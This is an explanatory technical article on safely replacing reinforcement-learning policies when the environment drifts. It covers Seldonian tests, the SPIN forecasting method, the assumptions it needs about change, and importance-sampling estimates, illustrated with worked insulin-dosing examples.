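# Safe policy improvement in changing environments by forecasting future performance

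## Replacing a policy safely when the environment drifts

Safe policy improvement means using past records to replace a working decision rule with a better one, while keeping the chance that the new rule is worse below a chosen limit. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions and their consequences. Researchers have proposed reinforcement learning systems for insulin dosing, sepsis treatment and online advertising, where a bad rule can harm patients or lose money.

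Most methods for safely replacing a policy assume that the environment will keep behaving as it did when the data were collected. This is often false, because patients' bodies change, customers' tastes shift with the seasons, and motors wear out. Some methods developed since about 2020 instead estimate how well a new policy would have performed in each past period, extend the trend to forecast its future performance, and switch to it only if the forecast passes a statistical test.

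### Insulin dosing as a decision problem

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, and many inject it before meals. A simple formula for the dose is one that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues used in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Science*:

dose = (current blood glucose − target blood glucose) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

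CF, the correction factor, is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose, in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. If a patient has a CF of 12, a CR of 10, a reading of 168 mg/dL and a target of 108, the dose for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate is (168 − 108)/12 + 60/10 = 11 units. If the patient's body then becomes 25% more sensitive to insulin, the right settings are a CF of 15 and a CR of 12.5, and the right dose is 8.8 units. The old settings still give 11, so the patient risks hypoglycemia, dangerously low blood sugar that can lead to confusion, coma and death.

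In reinforcement learning, the patient's condition at a given moment is the state, the dose is the action, and a number that scores the result is the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here, choosing a policy means choosing either a fixed pair of CF and CR values or a narrow range from which a new pair is drawn at random each morning. The randomness is useful because records made with a single fixed pair would contain no evidence about other pairs.

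A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of the whole arrangement: the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. An episode is one complete run of decisions, in this case a day. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = R⁰ + γR¹ + γ²R² + …

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The insulin experiments use a plain average over the minutes of the day instead. Each minute carries a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from 108 mg/dL, and lows cost twice as much as highs: a reading 40 below the target costs about 0.99, a reading 40 above it about 0.49. Any single day is partly luck, since meals vary, so the quantity of interest is a policy's performance, its expected return, written ρ(π) for a policy π.

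A single MDP does not fit a patient whose sensitivity changes. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a sequence of MDPs, one per episode. The states and actions stay the same, but the rewards and transition probabilities may change between episodes. This sequence is called a nonstationary decision process. Because a policy's performance can depend on the episode, ρ(π, i) denotes the performance of policy π in episode i.

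### The guarantee

Let k be the most recent finished episode, D the records up to that point, and π₀ the baseline policy, the trusted one already in use (the doctor's original settings, say). A learning algorithm, alg, takes in D and returns a policy, which may be a new one or simply π₀ again. The guarantee that Chandak and colleagues want from it is

Pr( ρ(alg(D), k + δ) ≥ ρ(π₀, k + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α

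With probability at least 1 − α, the chosen policy performs no worse than the baseline policy would in episode k + δ, which is δ episodes ahead. A typical α is 0.05.

Both sides of the inequality refer to the same future day, so the guarantee is relative. Suppose the doctor's settings score 60 today and will score 40 next month. A replacement that will score 45 next month satisfies the guarantee, even though the patient will be worse off than today. The baseline policy's future performance is also unknown, so it has to be estimated along with the replacement's.

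The 95% probability applies to the algorithm, not to any particular policy it returns. A different stretch of days would have produced different records and perhaps a different choice, and the algorithm must succeed in at least 95% of all such possible runs. Keeping the baseline policy counts as a success because the baseline is no worse than itself. An algorithm that switches in one run out of ten, and picks a worse policy in half of those switches, therefore still meets the guarantee. So does an algorithm that never switches, though it is useless because it never improves on the baseline.

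The safety requirement is simpler when the environment never changes. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) require that, with high probability, the new policy's performance be at least the old policy's performance minus a permitted loss. Their formula contains no episode number because a policy's performance in a fixed MDP is the same in every episode.

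### The method for an environment that stays the same

The forecasting work builds on a method for stationary environments from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The user picks α and a minimum acceptable performance, usually an estimate of the current policy's performance. The method then follows these steps.

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes into a training set and the other four fifths into a test set.
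2. Search the training set for one candidate policy, the proposed replacement. Among policies that look likely to pass the coming test, take the one with the highest predicted performance. If none looks likely to pass, take the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. On the test set, estimate the candidate's performance from each episode by importance sampling, which reweights recorded rewards by how much likelier the recorded actions are under the candidate than under the behavior policy, the policy in use at the time. Turn the estimates into a lower bound that holds with confidence 1 − α.
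4. If the bound reaches the minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays in place.

The data are split because a search over many policies will turn up some that look good by luck. If a test approves a bad policy with probability α, then testing two policies on the same data and accepting whichever passes can raise the probability of error to as much as 2α, and a real search covers far more than two. Testing only one candidate, on fresh data, keeps that probability at α. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh used the same kind of test on banks' online offers in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*. Their test returns "yes" if the new policy beats the baseline at the chosen confidence.

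How much data this takes depends on the lower bound, and the 2015 paper offers three. The first is a concentration inequality, which needs no false assumptions and is very cautious. The second, Student's t-test, treats the average of the estimates as normally distributed, which is roughly right for large samples. The third is a bootstrap, which resamples the estimates 2,000 times to measure how much their average varies. All three were tested on artificial data with the kind of heavy upper tail that importance sampling produces, with a 5% error rate allowed. The inequality had no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate started well under 5% and approached it as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

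This caution requires more data. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated control problem, the concentration inequality needed several hundred recorded episodes to approve an improvement. A version of the bootstrap that reran the procedure as data came in needed as few as 50. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car, and there were none on the other two test problems.

Those error rates apply to a single decision. If someone runs the procedure every month for a year at α = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad switch is only guaranteed to be at most 12 × 5% = 60%. The 2015 paper gave a bound of 2α for any number of runs, which Thomas (2017) corrected to the number of runs times α in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The true risk may well be lower, because the corrected bound adds up the error rates allowed for each run.

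The *Science* paper of 2019 generalized the procedure into a template for what its authors call Seldonian algorithms. (The name, UMass Amherst reported, comes from Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon.) The requirement is

Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

where g is any measure of undesirable behavior that the user cares to define, with positive values meaning trouble. The usual design has the same three parts as before: candidate search, a safety test on held-out data, and a refusal to return anything if the test fails. If g is the baseline policy's performance minus the candidate's, the template gives back safe policy improvement. Thomas and colleagues keep the plain name for algorithms whose guarantee is exact and use "quasi-Seldonian" for those that lean on reasonable but false assumptions, such as the normality behind the t-test.

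Their insulin experiment shows why it helps to have a constraint g separate from the reward. They defined g as the increase in the prevalence of low blood sugar, and compared a quasi-Seldonian algorithm with a conventional one that returned the policy with the highest estimated return. The conventional algorithm often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 simulated trials, and could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Because it had only 27 candidate policies, it skipped the held-out set and divided the allowed 5% chance of error among the comparisons.

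*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2015 test as a benchmark for its own method of safe policy improvement. Another family of methods, which Engelen and colleagues extend, follows the baseline policy wherever records are scarce and departs from it only where they are plentiful. In both cases the learning data come from a source that does not change over time, although Sawarni and colleagues offer some protection against small differences between the data and the conditions in which the policy is later used.

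### A bound on the wrong quantity

All three lower bounds in the 2015 method assume stationarity, because they treat the estimates, one per episode, as independent draws with the same expected value. Thomas and colleagues warned that without stationarity their guarantees are only approximate, and suggested that wrongly assuming a normal distribution might be a minor error compared with wrongly assuming a fixed environment.

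When performance drifts, the expected values differ, and a bound on their mean only bounds average past performance, which can be far from next month's performance. In a hypothetical example, a candidate policy gives larger insulin doses than the baseline policy. It would have done very well while the patient's insulin sensitivity was low, but worse each month as sensitivity rose. For simplicity, the baseline policy performs equally well throughout.

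| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Average | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate policy | 90 | 84 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 60 | 75 | 54 |
| Baseline policy | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Suppose each month has 30 days, daily returns vary around the month's value with a standard deviation of 10, and importance sampling adds no further noise. A t-based calculation that allows 2.5% error on each side then puts the candidate's average above about 72.9 and the baseline's below about 63.5, so the candidate passes by about nine points. But it was already behind the baseline in month 6, and in month 7 it scores eight points less than the baseline it replaced. More data from the same six months would only tighten the bounds around 75 and 62, making the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

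Slow drift is also risky. When Chandak and colleagues ran a stationary test of this kind in simulation, it approved bad policies more often under slow change than under fast change. Their explanation is that fast change makes the estimates vary so widely that they seldom meet the test's confidence requirement, so the baseline policy stays in place.

### Forecasting instead of averaging

The cause of the drift matters as well as its speed. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, distinguish three cases. Nonstationarity is passive when only outside causes change the environment, as when a patient's insulin sensitivity shifts for reasons unrelated to the dosing. It is active when the decision-maker's past actions change the environment. For example, repeated moderate hypoglycemia dulls a patient's ability to notice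 the next episode, and a robot that runs instead of walking wears out its motors. It is hybrid when both happen, as in public health, where medical infrastructure changes over the decades and the population's health also responds to earlier treatments.

The 2020 algorithm, SPIN (short for safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings), covers passive change only, and only where performance moves smoothly. Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable, because if anything at all may happen next, past records rule nothing out. SPIN keeps the Seldonian pattern of search, held-out test and fallback, repeated as new episodes come in, but it tests a forecast:

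1. For each past episode, estimate the return that the policy would have earned in it.
2. Treat those estimates as a time series, fit a trend, and extend it to episode k + δ.
3. Put bounds around the forecast with the wild bootstrap, which flips the signs of the trend's errors at random and refits many times.
4. Do this for both policies, and switch only if the candidate's lower bound lies above the baseline's upper bound.

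In the invented figures, a straight line fitted to the candidate's six months of results falls six points a month and reaches 54 in month 7. The baseline policy's figure for that month is 62, so the doctor's settings stay in place.

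## What must be assumed about how the environment changes

The forecast of 54 for month 7 assumes that the candidate policy's decline will continue for one more month. This cannot be proven from the six months of records, or from any longer record of past performance.

Suppose two patients' bodies behave identically up to today, so their records follow the same probability distribution. Next month, a candidate policy would do better than the baseline policy for the first patient and worse for the second. An algorithm that sees only the records adopts the candidate with the same probability in both cases. The safety guarantee limits that probability to α, say 5%, for the second patient, so the same limit applies to the first, however good the candidate would have been. Unless an assumption rules out cases like the second patient, an algorithm can satisfy the guarantee only by rarely adopting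 the candidate.

Every method in this area must assume that the environment won't change in certain ways. If this assumption rules out too few changes, the method never switches to a new policy. The safety guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes in a way that was ruled out.

### Limiting the speed of change

The obvious assumption is a speed limit on rewards and transition probabilities. Let Pₖ(s′ | s, a) be the probability, in episode k, that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let Rₖ(s, a) be the expected reward. For every state and action, and every pair of neighboring episodes, the limits are

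Σ |Pₖ(s′ | s, a) − Pₖ₊₁(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε_P (summing over s′), and |Rₖ(s, a) − Rₖ₊₁(s, a)| ≤ ε_R

In Theorem 1 of the SPIN paper, Chandak and colleagues turn these into a limit on the performance of any policy:

|ρ(π, k) − ρ(π, k + δ)| ≤ Lδ, where L = γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ)

R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can have. A function whose rate of change is capped in this way is Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant.

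The proof only needs to bound the change in performance between consecutive episodes, because the change over δ episodes is at most the sum of δ such changes. Performance equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average reward, in which each state is weighted by the discounted share of time the policy spends there. Changes in the rewards move this average by at most ε_R. Changes in the shares move it by at most R_max times their total change, which an earlier result bounds by γε_P/(1 − γ). Adding the two effects and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) gives L. The transition term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because a change in transitions affects all later states and once because the return adds up rewards over many steps.

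With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the formula becomes L = 9,900 ε_P + 100 ε_R, and returns lie between −100 and 100. If rewards stay fixed and ε_P is 0.02, one percentage point of probability can move from one next state to another (it counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives). Under the theorem, performance could then change by up to 198 in a single episode, when the full range of returns is only 200. An algorithm that relied on this bound alone would have to subtract 198 from the candidate policy's estimated performance and add 198 to the baseline's, so it could never switch to the candidate.

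Chandak and colleagues call the bound tight and give an example in which it holds with equality. The expected reward in the starting state drops from 1 to 0.8, and performance drops by 0.2, exactly the amount the formula allows. But the example sets γ = 0, so only the first reward counts and the transition term vanishes. The example therefore confirms the reward term but does not show whether the 9,900 in the transition term is too pessimistic.

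That term is in fact loose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, studied the same question for a model that differs slightly from reality. The usual proofs, they point out, count a fresh portion of misdirected probability at every step, and eventually count more than there is. They tracked how much the two distributions over states still overlap, and arrived at the exact worst case. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is

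1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

Rescaled to rewards between −1 and 1, this gives about 99.5 for the numbers above, half of what the theorem allows.

Half is still a very large change, and a version of Lobel and Parr's two-state example shows that it can happen. A policy sits in a good state that pays 1 at every step, for a return of 100. If each step then carries a 1% chance of slipping into a bad state that pays −1 forever, the return falls to about 0.5. To keep the change per episode below 2 points, ε_P would have to stay below about 0.0002, which allows only a hundredth of a percentage point of probability to move from one state to the other. Chandak and colleagues rightly conclude that limits this strict make the problem practically stationary. A better proof would not loosen them, because Lobel and Parr's bound is already exact. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms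 for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result for much the same reason, to argue that better simulators must come from a better learning objective.

### Planning for the worst case

A limit on how fast the environment can change is more useful when the planner also has a good model of the present. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) assumes that the planner knows today's rewards and transition probabilities, called a snapshot, and how fast they can change, but not in which direction. In this setting, the environment changes from one decision to the next, not just between episodes.

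The RATS (Risk-Averse Tree-Search) algorithm plans like a chess program, with the environment as the opponent. It builds a tree of possible futures and picks the action with the highest value at each of the agent's turns. At the environment's turns, it assumes the worst rewards and probabilities that could arise by that time, given the limit on how fast the environment can change.

They tested RATS on a small grid with a goal on either side of the start and holes that end the run with a penalty. The goal on the right is nearer, but sideways moves on one or both bridges to the goals begin to slip over time. A planner that used the snapshot as its model always went right, while RATS always started left, on the longer but safer route. RATS did better than the snapshot planner when the right-hand bridge became slippery, and worse when the left-hand one did. Across the cases, RATS's returns varied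 less, and its average over the worst 5% of runs was the highest, above even that of a planner that was given the true future but maximized the average return.

This guarantee differs from that of safe policy improvement. The policy with the best worst case can still do worse than the baseline policy if the worst-case change never happens, as in the example of the slippery left-hand bridge. The method also needs a lot of computation and a model of the environment, which SPIN does not need. The tree can have up to (states × actions)^depth end points, or about 260 billion with 20 states, 4 actions and a depth of 6.

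### Capping the total change

Research on bandits uses a looser restriction. A bandit problem is a decision problem without states: in each of T rounds the agent picks one of K options and receives a random reward. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the expected rewards change as often as they like, but cap the sum of the changes. If μₜᵏ is the expected reward of option k in round t, then

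Σ maxₖ |μₜᵏ − μₜ₊₁ᵏ| ≤ V_T (summing over rounds)

V_T is the variation budget. Slow drift can use it up over the whole run, or a few shocks can use it up early.

The usual measure of success is dynamic regret, the expected reward lost compared with choosing the best option in every round. Besbes and colleagues proved that the lowest regret any method can guarantee grows like (K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Their proof divides the run into batches and, at the start of each, makes one randomly chosen option slightly better than the rest. The advantage is too small to detect reliably before the batch ends, and nothing learned in one batch helps in the next. If the budget V_T grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the average loss per round does not approach zero. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) recovers the corresponding impossibility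 result for optimization, that regret must grow in proportion to T without some regularity over time.

The idea also applies to MDPs. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) use one budget for rewards and another for transition probabilities. Each budget adds up the largest change at every step from one episode to the next. An existing algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, has a near-optimal regret bound under such budgets, but they found that it did much worse in practice than it could have. Their modified versions cut its regret by up to 91%.

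A budget on the total change in rewards is not enough for safe policy improvement. Such a budget can be used to bound regret, but regret is summed over the whole run, so a method with low regret may still use a bad policy on many days. The budget also doesn't limit when the change happens. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one unit of budget remains, an option's reward can fall from 1 to 0 in the next round.

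Limiting how fast expected rewards can change, in addition to the budget, helps surprisingly little. Ruling out sudden changes in their trend helps much more. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proves that regret still grows like T^(2/3) when expected rewards must change continuously at a limited speed. If the slope cannot change abruptly either, regret grows like T^(3/5). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 4,000 instead of 10,000, compared with 1,000 when nothing changes.

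### Assuming a pattern in performance itself

SPIN's assumption goes further in this direction. Chandak and colleagues leave the rewards and transition probabilities alone and restrict the performance of each policy directly. For every policy π there must be a set of weights w such that, in every episode i from 1 to k + δ,

ρ(π, Mᵢ) = φ(i)w + ξᵢ

Mᵢ is the MDP of episode i, which is partly random, since a patient may catch a cold that day. φ(i)w is the trend, and ξᵢ is that day's departure from it. These departures must average zero and be independent. They may be larger in some episodes than in others, and their distribution need not be known. A cold that lasts a week violates independence, because a bad Monday then makes a bad Tuesday more likely.

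The advantage over Theorem 1 is that a policy's performance may hardly change even when part of the environment changes a lot. The theorem uses the largest change over all states and actions, including states the policy never visits. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forecasts SPIN uses. It argues that smooth changes in the environment should produce smooth changes in performance. Only one number per episode then needs forecasting, however complicated the environment is.

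The symbol φ stands for the basis functions, which turn an episode number into a short list of d numbers. The weights w say how much each of them contributes. With φ(i) = [1], the trend is a constant, which is the stationary assumption again. With φ(i) = [i, 1] it is a straight line. A Fourier basis consists of a constant and waves of different frequencies, sin(2πnx) and cos(2πnx) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. (If x is simply the episode number, every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1, so the user has to rescale time first, for instance to x = i/365.)

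The weights may differ between policies, but they do not change over time, and neither does the number of basis functions, d. This makes it possible to predict future performance from past returns. If the trend were a straight line and there were no noise, two episodes would determine all later performance. The assumption is also a severe restriction, because d stays fixed however many episodes are recorded. Returns are bounded, so no policy's performance can follow a sloping line forever. A Fourier basis avoids that problem because it repeats. With x = i/365, for example, the trend on day 400 must equal the trend on day 35. Chandak and colleagues concede that a fixed basis forces a global pattern of this kind on performance, and suggest autoregressive models, which predict each value from the ones just before it, to relax this restriction.

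The assumption is called "smooth performance", but the equation does not limit how much performance can change at once. If the basis includes a fast enough wave, performance may swing between extremes every few days, as long as it keeps doing so. A slow drift that the basis cannot express violates the assumption, as does a sudden jump, such as one caused by damage to a robot.

The same basis must fit the performance of every policy, because the search for a candidate may end on any of them. Suppose a patient's insulin sensitivity follows a perfect yearly wave and, for simplicity, a policy leaves the day's glucose reading c + b·sin(2πi/365) above the target. The penalty squares this distance, which adds a wave of twice the frequency, so a basis with only yearly waves fits the patient but not the policy's performance. Adding half-yearly waves solves this for any policy whose readings stay above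 the target all year. But the penalty is heavier for lows than for highs, so its formula changes whenever a policy's readings cross the target, and then no finite number of waves matches the policy's performance exactly. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that performance in their diabetes simulations can break the assumption, and they treat the trend there as a rough approximation.

A weaker condition might be enough, because the decision to switch depends on the difference in performance between two policies, and a shock that affects both equally doesn't change that difference. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) makes an assumption of this kind. It requires only the gaps in reward between options to change smoothly, not the reward of each option. SPIN forecasts each policy's performance separately, so it needs a trend for each.

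### What a test of fit can detect

Chandak and colleagues recommend using goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the assumption is reasonable before relying on it. These tests compare past estimates with the fitted trend. If a straight line is fitted to curved data, the errors will be mostly positive in some stretches and mostly negative in others. If bad days come in runs, neighboring errors will resemble each other. With enough data, a suitable test can detect both problems.

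It can detect them only in the past, however. The assumption also covers episodes k + 1 to k + δ, about which there are no data. The two patients from the start of the section would produce the same test results. Even a pattern that is already present can be hard to tell from another one, as the invented insulin figures show. Here is the candidate policy's performance if it follows a straight line, and if it follows a 14-month cycle:

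| | Months 1–6 | Month 7 | Month 10 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 90, 84, 78, 72, 66, 60 | 54 | 36 | 24 |
| 14-month cycle | 91, 86, 79, 71, 64, 59 | 57 | 71 | 86 |

A straight line fitted to the first six months of the cycle is within about one point of each month's value. With daily returns as noisy as before, a 30-day average has a standard error of about 1.8, so a test would rarely detect the poor fit. For month 7, the choice between the line and the cycle hardly matters, since both put the candidate below the baseline policy's 62. By month 10, one puts it above 62 and the other below. Forecasting only a short way ahead reduces the risk of choosing the wrong policy but does not remove it.

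Knowledge from outside the records can help more than another test. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that it is extremely hard to learn a future trend from the period number alone. They work with single decisions, such as which song to recommend, and ask the user to name features of time that recur, such as the day of the week, the season or holidays. To estimate a policy's value next December, their method weights data from past Decembers and uses a separate reward model meant to account for other changes. The estimate is biased to the extent that Decembers differ in ways this model misses. The method therefore still relies on an assumption about the future, but a shop manager would find that assumption easier to judge than a set of Fourier weights.

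*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) makes an assumption about the cause of the change: a single parameter accounts for all of it, and the agent sees a noisy reading of this parameter after each episode. The method forecasts the parameter and uses the forecast to predict future rewards and transition probabilities. For the diabetes patient, this would mean measuring insulin sensitivity itself. The paper also measures change by clock time rather than by episode, because the environment keeps changing between episodes. The two measures are equivalent when there is one episode a day, but not when each episode is a customer visit, since the fifth and sixth visits may be a day or a year apart and φ(i) treats either gap as one step.

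## Estimating what a policy would have earned in each past episode

SPIN fits its trend to a policy's performance in past episodes, but a candidate policy hasn't been used in any of them. The records only show what happened under the behavior policy, but they can still be used to estimate the candidate's performance because the behavior policy chose its actions partly at random and sometimes took the same actions the candidate would have taken.

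Suppose a day consists of a single decision. The behavior policy picks dose A or dose B with probability 0.5 each, while the candidate policy would pick A with probability 0.9. Dose A earns 10 and dose B earns 5, so the candidate's performance is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Dose A is rarer in the records than it would be under the candidate, so importance sampling multiplies its reward by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and multiplies the reward of dose B by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A day with dose A yields an estimate of 18, and a day with dose B yields an estimate of 1. Both are far from 9.5, but the two doses are equally likely under the behavior policy, so the estimate is 9.5 on average.

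### The per-decision formula

When an episode contains several decisions, the ratios multiply. Chandak and colleagues use a form called per-decision importance sampling in SPIN:

ρ̂(π, i) = C⁰R⁰ + γC¹R¹ + γ²C²R² + …

Cᵗ = [π(A⁰ | S⁰) / βᵢ(A⁰ | S⁰)] × … × [π(Aᵗ | Sᵗ) / βᵢ(Aᵗ | Sᵗ)]

Sᵗ, Aᵗ and Rᵗ are the state, action and reward at step t of episode i, and βᵢ is the behavior policy in that episode. Cᵗ is the importance weight of the reward at step t. Computing it requires only the recorded actions and the behavior policy's probability of choosing each one, so there is no need to store the old policies.

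Take an episode of two steps without discounting. At each step a good action earns 1 and a bad one earns nothing. The behavior policy picks the good action with probability 0.5, the candidate with probability 0.9. Four records are possible, all equally likely:

| Recorded actions | Recorded return | Estimate for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| good, good | 2 | 1.8 + 3.24 = 5.04 |
| good, bad | 1 | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 |
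| bad, good | 1 | 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 |
| bad, bad | 0 | 0 |

The first estimate is 5.04, although no policy can earn more than 2. The average of all four is 1.8, which is the candidate's true performance (0.9 at each of two steps). An estimator whose average equals the true value is unbiased.

The probability of a sequence of states and actions is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's action probabilities, and the environment's transition probabilities. Replacing the behavior policy with the candidate changes only the action probabilities. Dividing the sequence's probability under the candidate by its probability under the behavior policy therefore cancels the other factors and leaves Cᵗ. Multiplying rewards by Cᵗ turns an average over the behavior policy's episodes into an average over the candidate's, without any knowledge of how the environment works.

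Each reward's weight stops at its own step because later actions cannot affect that reward. Ordinary importance sampling, the older form, multiplies the whole return by the weight of the complete episode. This gives the same average, because in any state s the expected ratio is

Σ β(a | s) × π(a | s)/β(a | s) = Σ π(a | s) = 1 (summing over actions a)

This holds for each episode separately. The estimate for day 40 uses only the records of day 40, so it does not matter whether the patient's body worked differently on day 39.

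It matters why the body changed. With passive change, the patient's insulin sensitivity on day 40 doesn't depend on which policy was used before, but with active change it does. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a car whose brake pads wear down faster under a policy that brakes more. The records from day 40 come from a car whose brake pads were worn by the behavior policy. We can use them to estimate how a hard-braking candidate would have done that day in that car, but not how it would have done if it had also been driving the car on the earlier days. Methods for active change correct for this by using importance weights a second time.

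### One noisy point per episode

If the candidate itself had run the two-step episode, its return would have varied around 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.42. The estimates vary around the same value with a standard deviation of 1.99. How large this figure is depends on how often the behavior policy takes the actions that the candidate prefers:

| Behavior policy's probability of the good action | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
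|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Largest estimate | 2 | 2.39 | 5.04 | 24.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.99 | 4.96 |

In the column for 0.9, the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and the estimate is the recorded return. The same is true of the baseline policy while it stays in use, and its series of estimates is usually much less noisy than the candidate's. Once the system has switched policies a few times, the records come from several behavior policies and the size of the errors varies between stretches of episodes, which is one reason SPIN uses the wild bootstrap.

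The insulin figures in the earlier tables leave out the noise that importance sampling adds. Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two settings with equal probability each morning, the candidate policy would choose one of them with probability 0.9, and either setting earns about 90 in month 1. Each daily estimate is then about 162 or 18. The standard error of the 30-day average rises from 1.8 to about 13, while the forecast has to detect a decline of six points a month.

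The problem is much worse in longer episodes. If a ten-step episode consists entirely of good actions, the weight on the last reward is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Under the behavior policy, only one episode in 1,024 is like this on average, and the last weight is below 1 in about 95% of episodes. Yet these rare episodes account for 39% of the average estimate for the tenth reward. With one episode a day, a year of records has a 70% chance of containing none of them, and the estimates for that year will then tend to be too low. If one does occur, the estimate for that day will be far larger than those for the other days.

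A distribution like this has a heavy right tail, meaning that most values are small and a few are enormous. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured one on a simplified Mountain Car problem with 20 steps and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Across 100,000 episodes, the ordinary estimates averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, a standard tool for bounded quantities, gave a 95% lower bound on performance of −5,831,000, which is useless because the returns cannot be negative. They got a bound of 0.154 by cutting off every estimate above a threshold. This is legitimate for a lower bound because removing the upper tail can only reduce the average. Their bound, like those in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, assumes a fixed environment.

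The per-decision estimate usually varies less than the ordinary one. In the two-step example, its standard deviation is 1.99, compared with 2.71 for ordinary importance sampling. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) assumes that the behavior policy can take every action the other policy can, and proves that each term of the per-decision sum then varies no more than its ordinary counterpart. The sum itself can still vary more than the ordinary estimate. For example, suppose the first reward is always 1 and the second always −1. The return is always 0, so the ordinary estimate is too, but the per-decision estimate after two good actions is 1.8 − 3.24 = −1.44.

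In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) constructed two-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1 in which per-decision importance sampling also has higher variance than ordinary importance sampling. In one of them, the per-decision variance is 0.24 and the ordinary variance is 0.12. They also proved a condition under which the per-decision variance cannot be higher, and they expect it to hold when the new policy favors high-reward sequences, as a good candidate should. They showed that the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with episode length under mild assumptions.

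### Actions the behavior policy never takes

SPIN assumes full support, meaning that in every episode the behavior policy gives every action in every state a probability greater than some fixed c > 0. A weaker condition would be enough for unbiased estimates: the behavior policy can take every action the candidate can. The fixed minimum also keeps each ratio below 1/c, so the estimates are bounded, as SPIN's theorem about its confidence intervals requires.

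If the candidate uses an action that the behavior policy never takes, the formula in effect counts the missing rewards as zero. If rewards cannot be negative, this makes the estimate too low on average, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh show that their lower bound remains valid. But in the insulin problem the rewards are penalties and zero is the best possible score, so the estimate would treat a dangerous dose that the behavior policy never gives as harmless.

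The behavior policy therefore has to stay random. Chandak and colleagues encourage this with an entropy bonus, an extra term in the policy search that favors spreading probability over many actions. In experiments with Prognosticator, the forecasting algorithm that preceded SPIN, they found the results particularly sensitive to the size of the bonus. The policy adapted slowly if the bonus was too large and became almost deterministic if it was too small, which made later estimates from its records noisier.

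Often nobody has recorded the action probabilities, for instance because a doctor chose the doses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that one can estimate the behavior policy from the data for use in the formula. Chandak and colleagues warn that this may introduce bias and lead SPIN to approve bad policies more often. Small errors compound because the ratios are multiplied. If the true probability of the good action is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.45, each ratio for a good action becomes 2 instead of 1.8. After ten good actions, the weight is 1,024 instead of 357. Over all episodes, the weight at step ten averages about 2.4 instead of 1, so the candidate looks far better than it is.

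### Weighted importance sampling and weighted trends

The most common remedy is to divide by the weights. If Gᵢ is the recorded return of episode i and Cᵢ the weight of the complete episode, weighted importance sampling estimates performance as

Σ CᵢGᵢ / Σ Cᵢ (summing over episodes)

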